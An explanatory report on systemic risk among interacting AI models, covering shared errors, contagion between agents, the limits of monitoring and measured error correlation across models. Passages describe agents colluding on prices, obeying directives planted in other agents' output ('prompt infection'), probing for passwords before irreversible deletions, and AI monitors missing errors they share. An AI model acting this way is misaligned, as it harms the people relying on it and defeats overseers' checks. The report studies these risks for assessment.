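# Assessing groups of interacting AI models for systemic risk

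## What is systemic risk in a group of AI models?

Systemic risk is the risk that failures occur together, or spread, until a wider system stops doing its job. The term comes from finance, where the system is the network of banks and markets. Researchers and regulators now use it for AI too, because AI models rarely work alone any more. A hospital, a bank and a recruitment firm can all rely on products that run on the same model, and one company's AI system may act on text that another company's system wrote a second earlier.

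An AI ecosystem is a group of AI models, the agents that run on them and the companies that provide them, whose outputs, actions or failures affect one another. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, on which developers build many products and agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, sending or executing something, rather than only producing text. Most testing still covers one model at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though they will soon interact.

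Whether a failure is systemic depends on the system in which it happens. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, compare a computer virus that attacks an electricity network with one that attacks a gas network. The electricity can go off almost at once, but the gas network still has gas in its pipes, even though its control devices may fail too. An assessor therefore has to start from what the wider system is for and how long it can manage without the part that broke.

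### Harms that add up, failures that coincide, failures that spread

Suppose a tax chatbot gives a thousand people bad advice over a year, each time for a different reason. The total harm may be large, but it is a sum of separate harms. Earlier cases don't make later ones worse, and the tax office keeps working.

Now suppose an update makes the chatbot misread one deduction, and a thousand people file returns with the same error in the same week. This is a common shock, which is one fault or event that affects many systems at once because they share something. No taxpayer's mistake caused another's, but the tax office has to deal with all of them together.

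Contagion is the spread of a failure from one system to another through a link between them. For example, an accounting agent might misread a figure and send it to a forecasting agent at another firm, whose forecast leads a purchasing agent at a third firm to cancel its orders. The three agents may run on entirely different models, because contagion requires only a link between them.

Common shocks and contagion need different remedies, though people often confuse the two. Using a wider range of suppliers can soften a common shock, but it leaves in place the links through which contagion spreads. Slowing or cutting those links helps against contagion, but not when a thousand users are running the same faulty update.

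Not all academic definitions cover both routes. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collects several. In one, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz describes contagion, a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions. In another, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describe the breakdown of an entire system, by whatever route. *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks* (2018) explicitly includes both an extreme event that strikes the whole system and a few failures that cause the rest. The wider definition suits AI better, because a supervisor who looked only for chains would miss a thousand unconnected copies of one model failing at the same moment.

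### Ten hospitals

In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals each use an AI model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, and each model fails on 1% of days. The example isolates the effect of models failing together. In one version the ten models fail independently, and in the other they are identical, so when one fails they all do.

| | Ten independent models | Ten identical models |
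|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital's model fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more fail on the same day | 0.43% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail on the same day | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of failures per day is the same in both groups, ten times 0.01, or 0.1. Over ten years, the independent hospitals would have failures on about 349 days, nearly always at a single site. The identical hospitals would have failures on only 36 or 37 days, but at all ten sites each time.

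When one hospital's triage breaks down, ambulances can go to the other nine, but when all ten break down there is nowhere to send them. The tenth simultaneous failure therefore does more harm than the first, and the case for worrying about systemic risk rests on this difference. If harm rose in proportion to the number of failed models, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average and there would be no systemic risk to discuss.

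The identical case is a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that share major components. Its opposite is a polyculture. Real groups fall in between, and two measures describe their position. Error correlation is the degree to which different models are wrong on the same cases and in the same way. The effective number of models is the number of fully independent models that would give the same spread of risk as the real, partly similar ones. It is one for the identical hospitals and ten for the independent ones. It could be almost anything in that range for ten hospitals with ten different vendors, so the vendors' names are not enough to determine it.

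The figure of 1 in 10²⁰ assumes that the models fail independently, so it isn't a realistic forecast. Ten models from ten unrelated developers could still fail together in a power cut, or in an epidemic unlike anything in their training data. A shared cause of this sort is far more likely than ten independent failures, and the same would hold for a somewhat smaller group.

### What a test of one model can show

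A test of one triage model can establish the 1% failure rate. This is useful because if the developer halves that rate, expected failures halve in both versions of the example. In the monoculture, testing the shared model also tests for simultaneous failure, provided someone knows that all ten hospitals use it.

The test cannot distinguish between the two versions. Ten evaluators visiting ten hospitals would each report a figure of 1%, whether the chance of a total breakdown is negligible or one day in a hundred. To find out which it is, somebody has to compare the dates of the failures across all ten hospitals, and no single hospital holds all the records.

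Testing models separately also can't show how they will interact. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each convention works where all drivers follow it. When the two specialised models were put together in 40 simulated driving scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31. Models without the special training failed in two. The experiment was designed to create a clash and used old models in a small number of scenes, so it is evidence that such failures can happen but provides little evidence of how often they would. It also shows that differences between models, which can prevent failures, can cause them too.

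That experiment was a joint test, an evaluation in which many models or agents interact and the evaluator measures the group's outcome. If the agents run on different underlying models, they form a mixed population. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues for joint tests in general, on the ground that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents. This slightly overstates the case, because a test of one agent can reveal a contributing factor, such as whether it obeys instructions hidden in another agent's message, though not how much harm the group would do as a result. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI traders in simulated markets, goes further and argues that a model can excel on every standard evaluation while adding correlated risk that no current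 audit would detect.

### The macroprudential idea

Bank supervisors ran into this problem decades ago. They use the word macroprudential for concern with the safety of a whole system, and microprudential for concern with the safety of each firm in it. Clement (2010), in *The term “macroprudential”*, traced the word to the minutes of a June 1979 meeting of the Cooke Committee, an international group of bank supervisors that later became the Basel Committee. The authorities were worried about how fast banks were lending to developing countries. A Bank of England paper from that October explained why checks on each bank might not be enough. Lending can grow at a rate that looks sustainable for each bank but not for all of them together. A bank that focuses on interest rates may also underestimate the risk that funding dries up across the market. The word first appeared in a public document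 in 1986 and became common only after the 2008 financial crisis.

The clearest early statement is a speech to bank supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, in which Crockett (2000) compared the financial system to a portfolio where each security is one institution. A microprudential supervisor gives equal and separate attention to each institution, while a macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, and therefore which institutions are likely to fail together and how much the economy depends on each. A macroprudential supervisor can tolerate the occasional failure of a single bank.

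Crockett, who then ran the Bank for International Settlements, also described how sensible decisions can add up to a bad result. A bank that lends more cautiously in a recession protects itself, but if all banks do so, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad. The same could happen with the hospitals. Each would be right to choose the best triage model on the market, but if all ten did so, the result would be a monoculture.

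He also judged that costly financial crises more often than not come from many institutions being exposed to the same risk, though they can start when one firm collapses and drags down others. This was a practitioner's reading of past crises, and he gave no count. If AI resembles finance in this respect, an assessor should look for what models share before mapping how they connect.

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Haldane, a Bank of England official, and May, an Oxford zoologist, compared the banking crisis to a dispute in ecology. Ecologists in the 1960s had believed that richer webs of species were more stable, but May's mathematics suggested the opposite. If a large number of species, each stable on its own, are linked at random, the whole system becomes unstable once mα² exceeds 1, where m is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. With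 links of strength 0.5, the limit is four links per species. This proved, for a simplified model, that connecting individually safe parts can produce an unsafe system.

Haldane and May's simplest banking model is a forerunner of the hospital example. There are N banks and N unrelated kinds of asset, each with a small probability ε of losing so much value that a bank holding only that asset would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, any given bank fails with probability ε, and all of them fail with probability εᴺ. If every bank holds an equal slice of every asset, Haldane and May put a bank's chance of failure at Nᴺεᴺ/N!. Because the banks are now identical, this is also the chance that they all fail at once. With ten banks and an ε of 1%, spreading the assets this way makes each bank much safer but makes it about 2,800 times more likely that all ten fail together, though this is still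 very rare.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because banks that spread their holdings each become safer in return for the shared risk, whereas hospitals gain nothing simply from buying the same model as each other. They benefit only if the shared model is better than the ones they would otherwise have bought.

Haldane and May called their models deliberately oversimplified, and noted that ecosystems have survived a long evolution, while governments have helped shape banking. The physicist Neil Johnson still thought they had moved too quickly from toy models to policy. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, he asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. His objection applies at least as strongly to AI, which has no long record of crises to check a model against.

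Some of the supervisors' vocabulary does apply to AI models. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, in a policy note drawn from their December 2025 report for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, list five sources of systemic risk in finance. Two of these, debt and funding slow-to-sell assets with money that depositors can withdraw at once, concern balance sheets. The other three, common exposures, interconnectedness and a lack of substitutes when a critical supplier fails, have direct counterparts among AI models. Two measures follow from these three. Concentration is the share of use or supply held by a few models or providers. Exposure is how much a particular organisation or sector would lose if a particular model or provider failed. A hospital whose nurses can do triage by hand can have little exposure even when the market is highly concentrated.

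### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose an AI-specific scheme that sorts systemic risks by the level at which they arise. The right-hand column below applies each level to the hospitals.

| Level | How the risk arises | Among the ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations adopt one model, and its errors reach all of them | All ten buy the same triage model |
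| Multiple models | Different models fail in step, for example because they learned from similar data | Ten vendors trained on the same patient records |
| Model and platform | A model inside a large platform creates feedback loops or spreads harmful output | A regional booking platform steers patients by the models' scores, and the models then learn from where patients went |
| Model and institution | A model becomes part of how an institution makes high-stakes decisions | The health authority sets hospital budgets by the models' scores |

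Their example for the single-model level is a leading language model whose biased outputs appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. For the platform level, they cite Grok, the chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent in large numbers on the social network X. For the institutional level, they cite predictive policing, where software trained on past arrests can entrench the discrimination in those arrests.

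"Single-model" here refers to one model with a great many users, so it describes a monoculture. A laboratory test of that model would not reveal how many organisations depend on it. The scheme is conceptual and includes no measurements of how likely each level is. Hacker and colleagues want it to replace the narrower approach of the EU's AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

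They define systemic risk broadly, by four features: large scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets effects cascade. By these criteria, they count AI's energy and water use as a systemic risk. That harm is serious, but much of it is the sum of many separate contributions. It would grow in the same way even if no two models ever failed together, so an assessment of joint failure would reveal little about it.

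### When agents interact

Hammond and colleagues classify failures first by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, as the two driving models did. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than they could have reached together, for example by exhausting a common resource. In collusion, agents cooperate when nobody outside the group wants them to, as when pricing agents that should compete keep prices high.

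Seven risk factors make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information or be unable to make promises that others can trust. A small change in one agent or one connection can alter the behaviour of a whole network. Competition can favour agents with undesirable traits, and agents that keep adapting to each other can fall into feedback loops. Agents that are harmless individually may combine into a group with new goals or abilities. Finally, grouping agents creates new ways to attack them.

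This taxonomy includes correlated failure as only one entry under network effects, titled "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures". The three failure modes depend on agents' objectives, but ten triage models can break down on the same morning without having objectives regarding each other or even being in contact. An assessor who worked only from the failure modes could therefore miss the hospital example.

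Some case studies behind the list come from deployed systems, including the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010 and pricing software at German petrol stations. Others, like the driving scenes, are experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the report, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

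## How can models that are safe alone fail together?

A group of AI models can fail badly even when each member has passed its own tests. The members may share a source of error, pass faults to one another or copy one another's behaviour. Few such failures are on record among deployed AI systems, so most reasoning about them is informal or mathematical.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that once one model's output becomes another's input, small deviations can grow through feedback and imitation, even if every model complies with its own rules. Their argument is conceptual: they leave experiments to later work and give no way to tell how much feedback is too much.

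In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) address that question by proving theorems, which they check against simulations with invented parameters. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they describe the August 2026 paper as preliminary and its views as their own.

Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its components considered separately. But an assessor who knows how alike the agents are and how they are connected can predict the results of the mechanisms below with fairly simple arithmetic.

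### Common shocks

Suppose the errors of N models vary from day to day, each with the same variance, s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and the errors of any two models have the same correlation, r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average error across the group measures how badly the whole system is doing on a given day.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rs². Turning the sum into an average divides its variance by N²:

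variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding models shrinks (1 − r)/N towards zero but leaves r alone. However many models there are, the variance never falls below s²r.

The effective number of models follows directly. The average of n independent models would have a variance of s²/n, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

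With 100 models and a correlation of r = 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about 2, so the hundred models spread risk about as well as two independent ones would. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a modest correlation keeps it low.

| Correlation (r) | 10 models | 100 models | 1,000 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
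| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

If a region has 100 hospitals whose triage models each fail on 1% of days, an average of one hospital is without its model on any given day. If the failures are independent, the share of hospitals affected has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the correlation between any two models' failures is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 7 points, and it would still be about 7 if the region added 900 hospitals with the same failure rate and correlation.

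Pairs of real models won't all have the same correlation. If the variances are equal, the average correlation over all pairs can replace r, and that average has to be measured.

Even an accurate r does not determine how likely all the models are to fail together. Consider a smaller region with ten such hospitals and r again at 0.5, which makes their models equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. In one arrangement, all ten models use one shared server on a random half of days and separate servers on the rest. Each server fails on 1% of days, so all ten models fail together about one day in 200. In another arrangement, about 2% of days bring unusual patients. On those days each model has a roughly 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, and on other days none fails. Each hospital's failure rate is still 1% and r is still 0.5, but all ten models fail together only about one day in 47,000.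 Assessing the risk of total breakdown therefore requires a measure of the worst outcomes as well as a measure of spread.

### Contagion

Suppose each agent sends its work to k others, and each recipient picks up a fault in it with probability p. One faulty agent then makes kp other agents faulty on average, those make (kp)² more faulty, and so on. The product kp is called the branching ratio.

If k is 4 and p is 0.2, the ratio is 0.8, so each round of new faults is smaller than the last on average. The expected total number of faulty agents, including the first, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If p is 0.3, the ratio is 1.2, so each round is larger than the last on average until few unaffected agents remain. In the tenth round, the average number of new faults is about 0.1 when p is 0.2 and about 6 when p is 0.3.

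Small changes matter most when the ratio is close to 1. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.24 increases the ratio to 0.96 and the expected total from 5 agents to 25. An update that made agents slightly more trusting of each other's messages could do this, but it would look like a minor change in a test of one agent.

Nagaraj and Lee prove the threshold for a very large network in which links fall at random. When the branching ratio β is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the agents, where S solves S = 1 − exp(−βS). If β is 1.2, a large outbreak reaches 31% of the agents. A fault that starts at a random agent also has a 31% chance of setting off a large outbreak. The other 69% of faults die out early, even though the network is unsafe. Five faults in a row would die out early about 15% of the time, so a short clean record is weak evidence that the ratio is below 1.

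The theorem assumes that a fault starts with one randomly chosen agent and crosses each link with the same probability, independently of the other links. Nagaraj and Lee expect networks of other shapes to have some threshold too, but not at exactly the same value.

The independence assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, because a misleading message that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Suppose one fault in five fools every copy and the other four fool none. The average p is still 0.2. The average ratio is still 0.8, which looks safe, but the ratio for the fault that fools every copy is 4, and in a large random network such a fault can reach about 98% of the agents. Using copies of one model can therefore make contagion worse as well as cause common shocks.

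Agents that exchange text can also infect each other in more than one way. A compromised agent might use a password it shares with another agent, or send that agent a harmful request that looks authorised. Bisconti and colleagues call a related process "prompt infection", in which one model accepts a directive in another's output as a valid instruction. Nagaraj and Lee give the technical route a ratio of 0.8 and the persuasive route 0.4. Each is below 1, but they add up to 1.2, and in a simulation with 4,000 agents the outbreak reached 31% of them.

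Adding the two ratios is valid only if an agent that has been talked into something harmful can then spread the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, the larger ratio determines whether the outbreak grows, and because that ratio is 0.8 here, the outbreak would die out. Nagaraj and Lee think such an agent can usually spread the fault by both routes where agents write to a shared workspace, but they have no measurements. An auditor who added the ratios would be erring on the side of caution.

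### What segmentation does

Segmentation divides a network into blocks with no links between them. It doesn't change the branching ratio, but it limits how far one outbreak can spread. With m equal blocks, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most S/m of all agents, where S is the share it would reach without segmentation. At a branching ratio of 2, S is about 80%, so four blocks cap the outbreak at 20% and sixteen cap it at 5%. A greater variety of models does lower the branching ratio, because a fault that works on one model may not work on another. Nagaraj and Lee write in their abstract that both measures "lower the threshold", but the threshold in the theorem stays at 1.

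In a later theorem in the same paper, about faults that arrive over time, splitting the network into m blocks instead divides the ratio itself by m. The two results describe different changes to the network. The 20% cap applies if each agent keeps the same number of contacts but has them all within its own block. If the operator cuts the links between blocks without replacing them, each agent has fewer contacts. With four blocks, a ratio of 2 then falls to 0.5, and outbreaks reach two agents on average before dying out. Anyone who proposes segmentation should therefore specify whether the cut links will be replaced.

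The cap also holds only if the fault starts in one place. An attacker who compromises one agent in every block could reach as many agents as in the undivided network. And if the blocks stop agents from sharing passwords but not from exchanging messages, they do not contain an outbreak that can spread by persuasion alone.

### Agents that respond to each other

In a hypothetical group of a hundred purchasing agents, each runs on a different model from a different developer. They can see each other's orders, and each changes its own order by a fraction λ of the average change among the others. One agent misreads a figure and orders ten extra pallets.

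If λ is 0.5, the other agents respond to an extra order of 10 pallets by ordering five more between them, the response to those adds 2.5, and so on. The extra orders total 10/(1 − 0.5), or 20 pallets. If λ is 0.9, they total 100. The group has multiplied a small disturbance by 1/(1 − λ), even though no fault has passed between the agents and they share no component.

If all hundred agents make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel before this multiplier acts on what is left, which limits the damage. With λ at 0.6, the group's average order is as variable as that of only 16 agents that ignore one another, since 100 × (1 − 0.6)² = 16. That equivalent number keeps growing with the group, reaching 160 for a thousand agents, whereas it has a ceiling when the models' errors are correlated. Nagaraj and Lee prove that in a very large group, mutual response raises the average level of harm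 and amplifies any existing common shock but creates no systemic risk by itself, provided that agents respond in proportion to the average of their peers and λ is constant and below 1.

Their more surprising theorem drops the assumption that λ is constant. Suppose agents rely on each other more when conditions are bad, as people often do. In the numerical example, every agent runs on a different model, and λ is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 under stress. Stress occurs 3% of the time. Average harm is 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 under stress, in arbitrary units, however many agents there are. The agents' shared tendency to defer under stress acts as a common shock, which a wider choice of models does not reduce.

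Separating the agents into groups that face independent conditions narrows the gap between the worst outcomes and average harm, but only slowly. In simulation, the gap falls from 0.121 with one group to 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Independent conditions are also hard to arrange, because a disorderly market affects everyone in it.

We don't know whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture. They cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test originally run on finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans, which suggests that λ is fairly low in ordinary conditions. Models told to maximise profit were somewhat more willing to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The experiment did not vary stress, but repeating it with less time or with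 conflicting information would test the conjecture directly.

### Harm from one agent

Nagaraj and Lee build their account of group harm on a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the money it would lose, times the amount at stake. For an AI agent they write

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability that an agent takes at least one harmful action depends on how long it works without a check. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, that probability over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.4% per step and 12 steps, it is 4.7%. Doubling the steps raises it to 9.2%, slightly less than double, although the paper states that it rises more than proportionally with the number of steps.

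Severity is the size of the damage times the fraction that is never recovered. Reach, also called the blast radius, is how many accounts, records or systems an action can affect.

An attack can make harm more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach all at once. In the simulation, it raises the chance of harm per step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the harm from 85% to 25% and multiplies reach by 2.5. At these rates, a hypothetical payments agent that can normally reach ten accounts, with $1,000 at stake in each, would cause expected harm of about $70 in a normal 12-step session and about $17,000 in one under attack.

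Multiplying the three averages therefore gives too low a figure. In the simulation, where an attack affects 3% of sessions, that method gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. Attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. All these numbers are invented for illustration, but the warning applies to any risk assessment that estimates probability, severity and reach separately and then multiplies them.

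### The floor under a group's harm

Nagaraj and Lee measure a group's risk by expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. Expected shortfall differs between the two hospital arrangements, even though their correlation was the same.

They assume that each agent's harm has two parts. One is independent of the other agents' and has a mean of μ. The other comes from a common shock, which occurs with probability P and adds harm of size M to the group's average. If t is the share of worst cases under study, and P is no larger than t, expected shortfall approaches a fixed value as the group grows:

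floor = MP/t + μ

For example, if M is 1, P is 3%, t is 5% and μ is 0.15, the shock occurs in 3% of periods, and those periods make up three-fifths of the worst 5%. The floor on expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, although average harm is only 0.18. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, expected shortfall was 0.752. Without the common shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the group grew.

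This result about worst outcomes parallels the limit s²r on variance. The proof is sound, but the conclusion is largely contained in the assumption that a shock hits the whole group at once and does not shrink as agents join. Whether and how often a shared foundation model produces such shocks is an empirical question.

Sharing a model also doesn't always remove all the benefit of having many agents. In another simulation, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245 against its worst 1% of outcomes. With 256 agents, the buffer per agent is $153 if they are independent and $782 if they share a model. The shared-model buffer is about five times the independent one, but only about a third of what a single agent needs. Nagaraj and Lee write elsewhere that a fleet on a shared model earns essentially no credit for diversification, which overstates their result.

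### Irreversible harm and the limits of monitoring

Their strongest claim is about irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending an irrevocable payment. They argue that monitoring can lower the risk of these actions only to a certain point, and that lowering it further requires prevention, such as never giving the agent permission to delete the database.

The version for groups again has a floor:

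floor = θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)P/t

Here θ is the size of the irreversible harm, φ₀ is the chance that an agent causes it in ordinary times, and φ is the chance during a common shock. The share of agents exposed to the shock is g, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. If θ is 1, φ₀ is 1%, φ is 50%, every agent is exposed, and P and t keep their earlier values, the floor is 0.304. Either halving the exposed share or raising c to 0.5 lowers the floor to 0.157. Adding agents or human review does not change it.

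Review makes no difference because the theorem assumes it happens only after the irreversible action. The simulation uses the same assumption, so its flat line for review confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real reviewers. In many systems, though, a person approves a payment before it is sent. In Nagaraj and Lee's own first simulation, human review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible transfers.

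They acknowledge the problem in their theorem for a single agent. In its numerical example, the operator will accept an expected shortfall of $2,500, but without prevention the expected shortfall is at least about $29,700, whatever the operator spends on review or recovery. If review can block an irreversible action with probability q, this lower bound shrinks by a factor of 1 − q. When q is 90%, the bound is about $2,970, still above the operator's limit. Once q passes about 92%, the bound falls below $2,500 and no longer proves that prevention is necessary.

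Imperfect review can still allow a lot of harm at scale. In the first simulation, even the fullest review lets through about 6.6 irreversible events per 10,000 sessions, which would be about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. A reviewer who catches nearly everything may therefore be adequate for an agent that makes ten payments a day but inadequate for one that makes a million.

Another theorem covers monitoring while agents run. If irreversible events arrive at a constant rate Λ, the chance of at least one during a period T is 1 − exp(−ΛT), no matter what the operator monitors or how quickly it reacts. At a rate of one event per 50 years, the chance over ten years is about 18%. The theorem assumes that the irreversible action takes no time and that nothing the operator does while the system is running changes the rate.

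The second assumption is hard to accept in general. An agent about to delete a database may first look for passwords or test its permissions, and an operator who sees this can shut it down. In a group, the first agent's failure may also warn the operator in time to stop the others. The theorem applies only where harm comes without warning and from all the agents at once.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can work if the action takes longer than detection and reaction combined, and they say it is decisive for reversible harm. They classify a required delay before a payment becomes final as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. But such a delay helps only if a person or another system checks the payment before the delay ends, so their contrast between prevention and monitoring depends partly on how they define the two words.

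The monitor may itself be an AI model. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisory models built on the same foundations as the agents they monitor can inherit the same biases and so miss the agents' errors. In the correlation formula, such a monitor raises N by one but barely raises the effective number.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude from these theorems that authorities should act before problems occur to limit shared dependence on any one foundation model, but this policy is disputed.

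### Telling the mechanisms apart

None of the parameters in the paper comes from a real deployment. Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem, and the probability of a common shock is especially hard to estimate because an operator may have seen one such event or none. They recommend assuming a range of values and checking how much the result changes.

An assessor could not identify the cause of joint failures from a record of them alone. If fifty agents fail in the same hour, they may share a fault, one may have infected the rest, or all may have been following each other. These causes can produce the same number of failures, so more records of the same kind won't distinguish them, but each needs a different remedy. To find the cause, the assessor would have to deliberately change something, such as which agents can contact each other, and see whether the joint failures change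 too.

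## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from rival developers make the same mistakes much more often than independent models would. In most tests, the correlation between two models' errors is between about 0.25 and 0.55. Under the effective-number formula, even a very large group of such models is equivalent to only two to four independent ones. Nearly all of these figures come from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. The figures also depend considerably on how researchers measure similarity.

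### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer. In the hypothetical test below, four models answer ten questions with four options each. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | A | B |
| Strong model 1 | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | A | **C** |
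| Strong model 2 | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | **D** | B |
| Weak model 1 | B | D | A | C | A | **C** | **A** | **B** | **D** | **D** |
| Weak model 2 | B | D | A | C | A | **C** | **A** | **B** | **C** | **A** |

The two strong models agree on eight questions, and so do the two weak ones. The strong models agree only because they are usually right, and they have no mistakes in common. The weak models fail on the same five questions and choose the same wrong answer on three of them.

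Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It compares the agreement between two models with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With four options and accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3. The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option. For the strong pair it is 81.3%, so their 80% agreement gives a CAPA of −0.07, about what independent models would score. For the weak pair the expected agreement is 33.3% and CAPA is 0.70.

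An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right or wrong. It would give the weak pair a perfect 1, although their wrong answers differ on two questions. CAPA can also use the probabilities models assign to each option. If one model gives an option 51% and another gives it 49%, they nearly agree, even if their top choices differ.

Another approach is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. The weak pair's score is three out of five, while the strong pair has no score because its models never get the same question wrong. When models give a number instead of choosing an option, researchers subtract the correct value from each model's number and correlate the resulting errors.

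### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often models gave the same wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match about 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

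Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Question writers often include an option that a careless reader would choose, and two people with nothing in common might both choose it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

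More accurate models made more similar errors. A regression on the Helm data predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity, measured with CAPA, also rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

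Shared mistakes matter when AI systems check other AI systems. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. They found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Developers often have several models vote on whether an answer is good. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 questions, and Kohli took their majority view as the right answer.

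The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they also gave the same wrong label. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The number of effective votes was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other datasets. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn at random from the human labellers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but this comparison favours people because the right answer was defined as the one most labellers gave.

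*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports a similar result: 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so voting can help even when the effective number of votes is low.

A disappointing majority vote also doesn't prove that errors are correlated. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Correlated errors could explain this, but so could weaker models outvoting a stronger one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that, on average, voting did worse than the best member of the trio. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a mixed trio beat three samples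 from the best single model by about 2.7 percentage points.

### Three forecasters

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events on the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models seemed likely to have seen in training.

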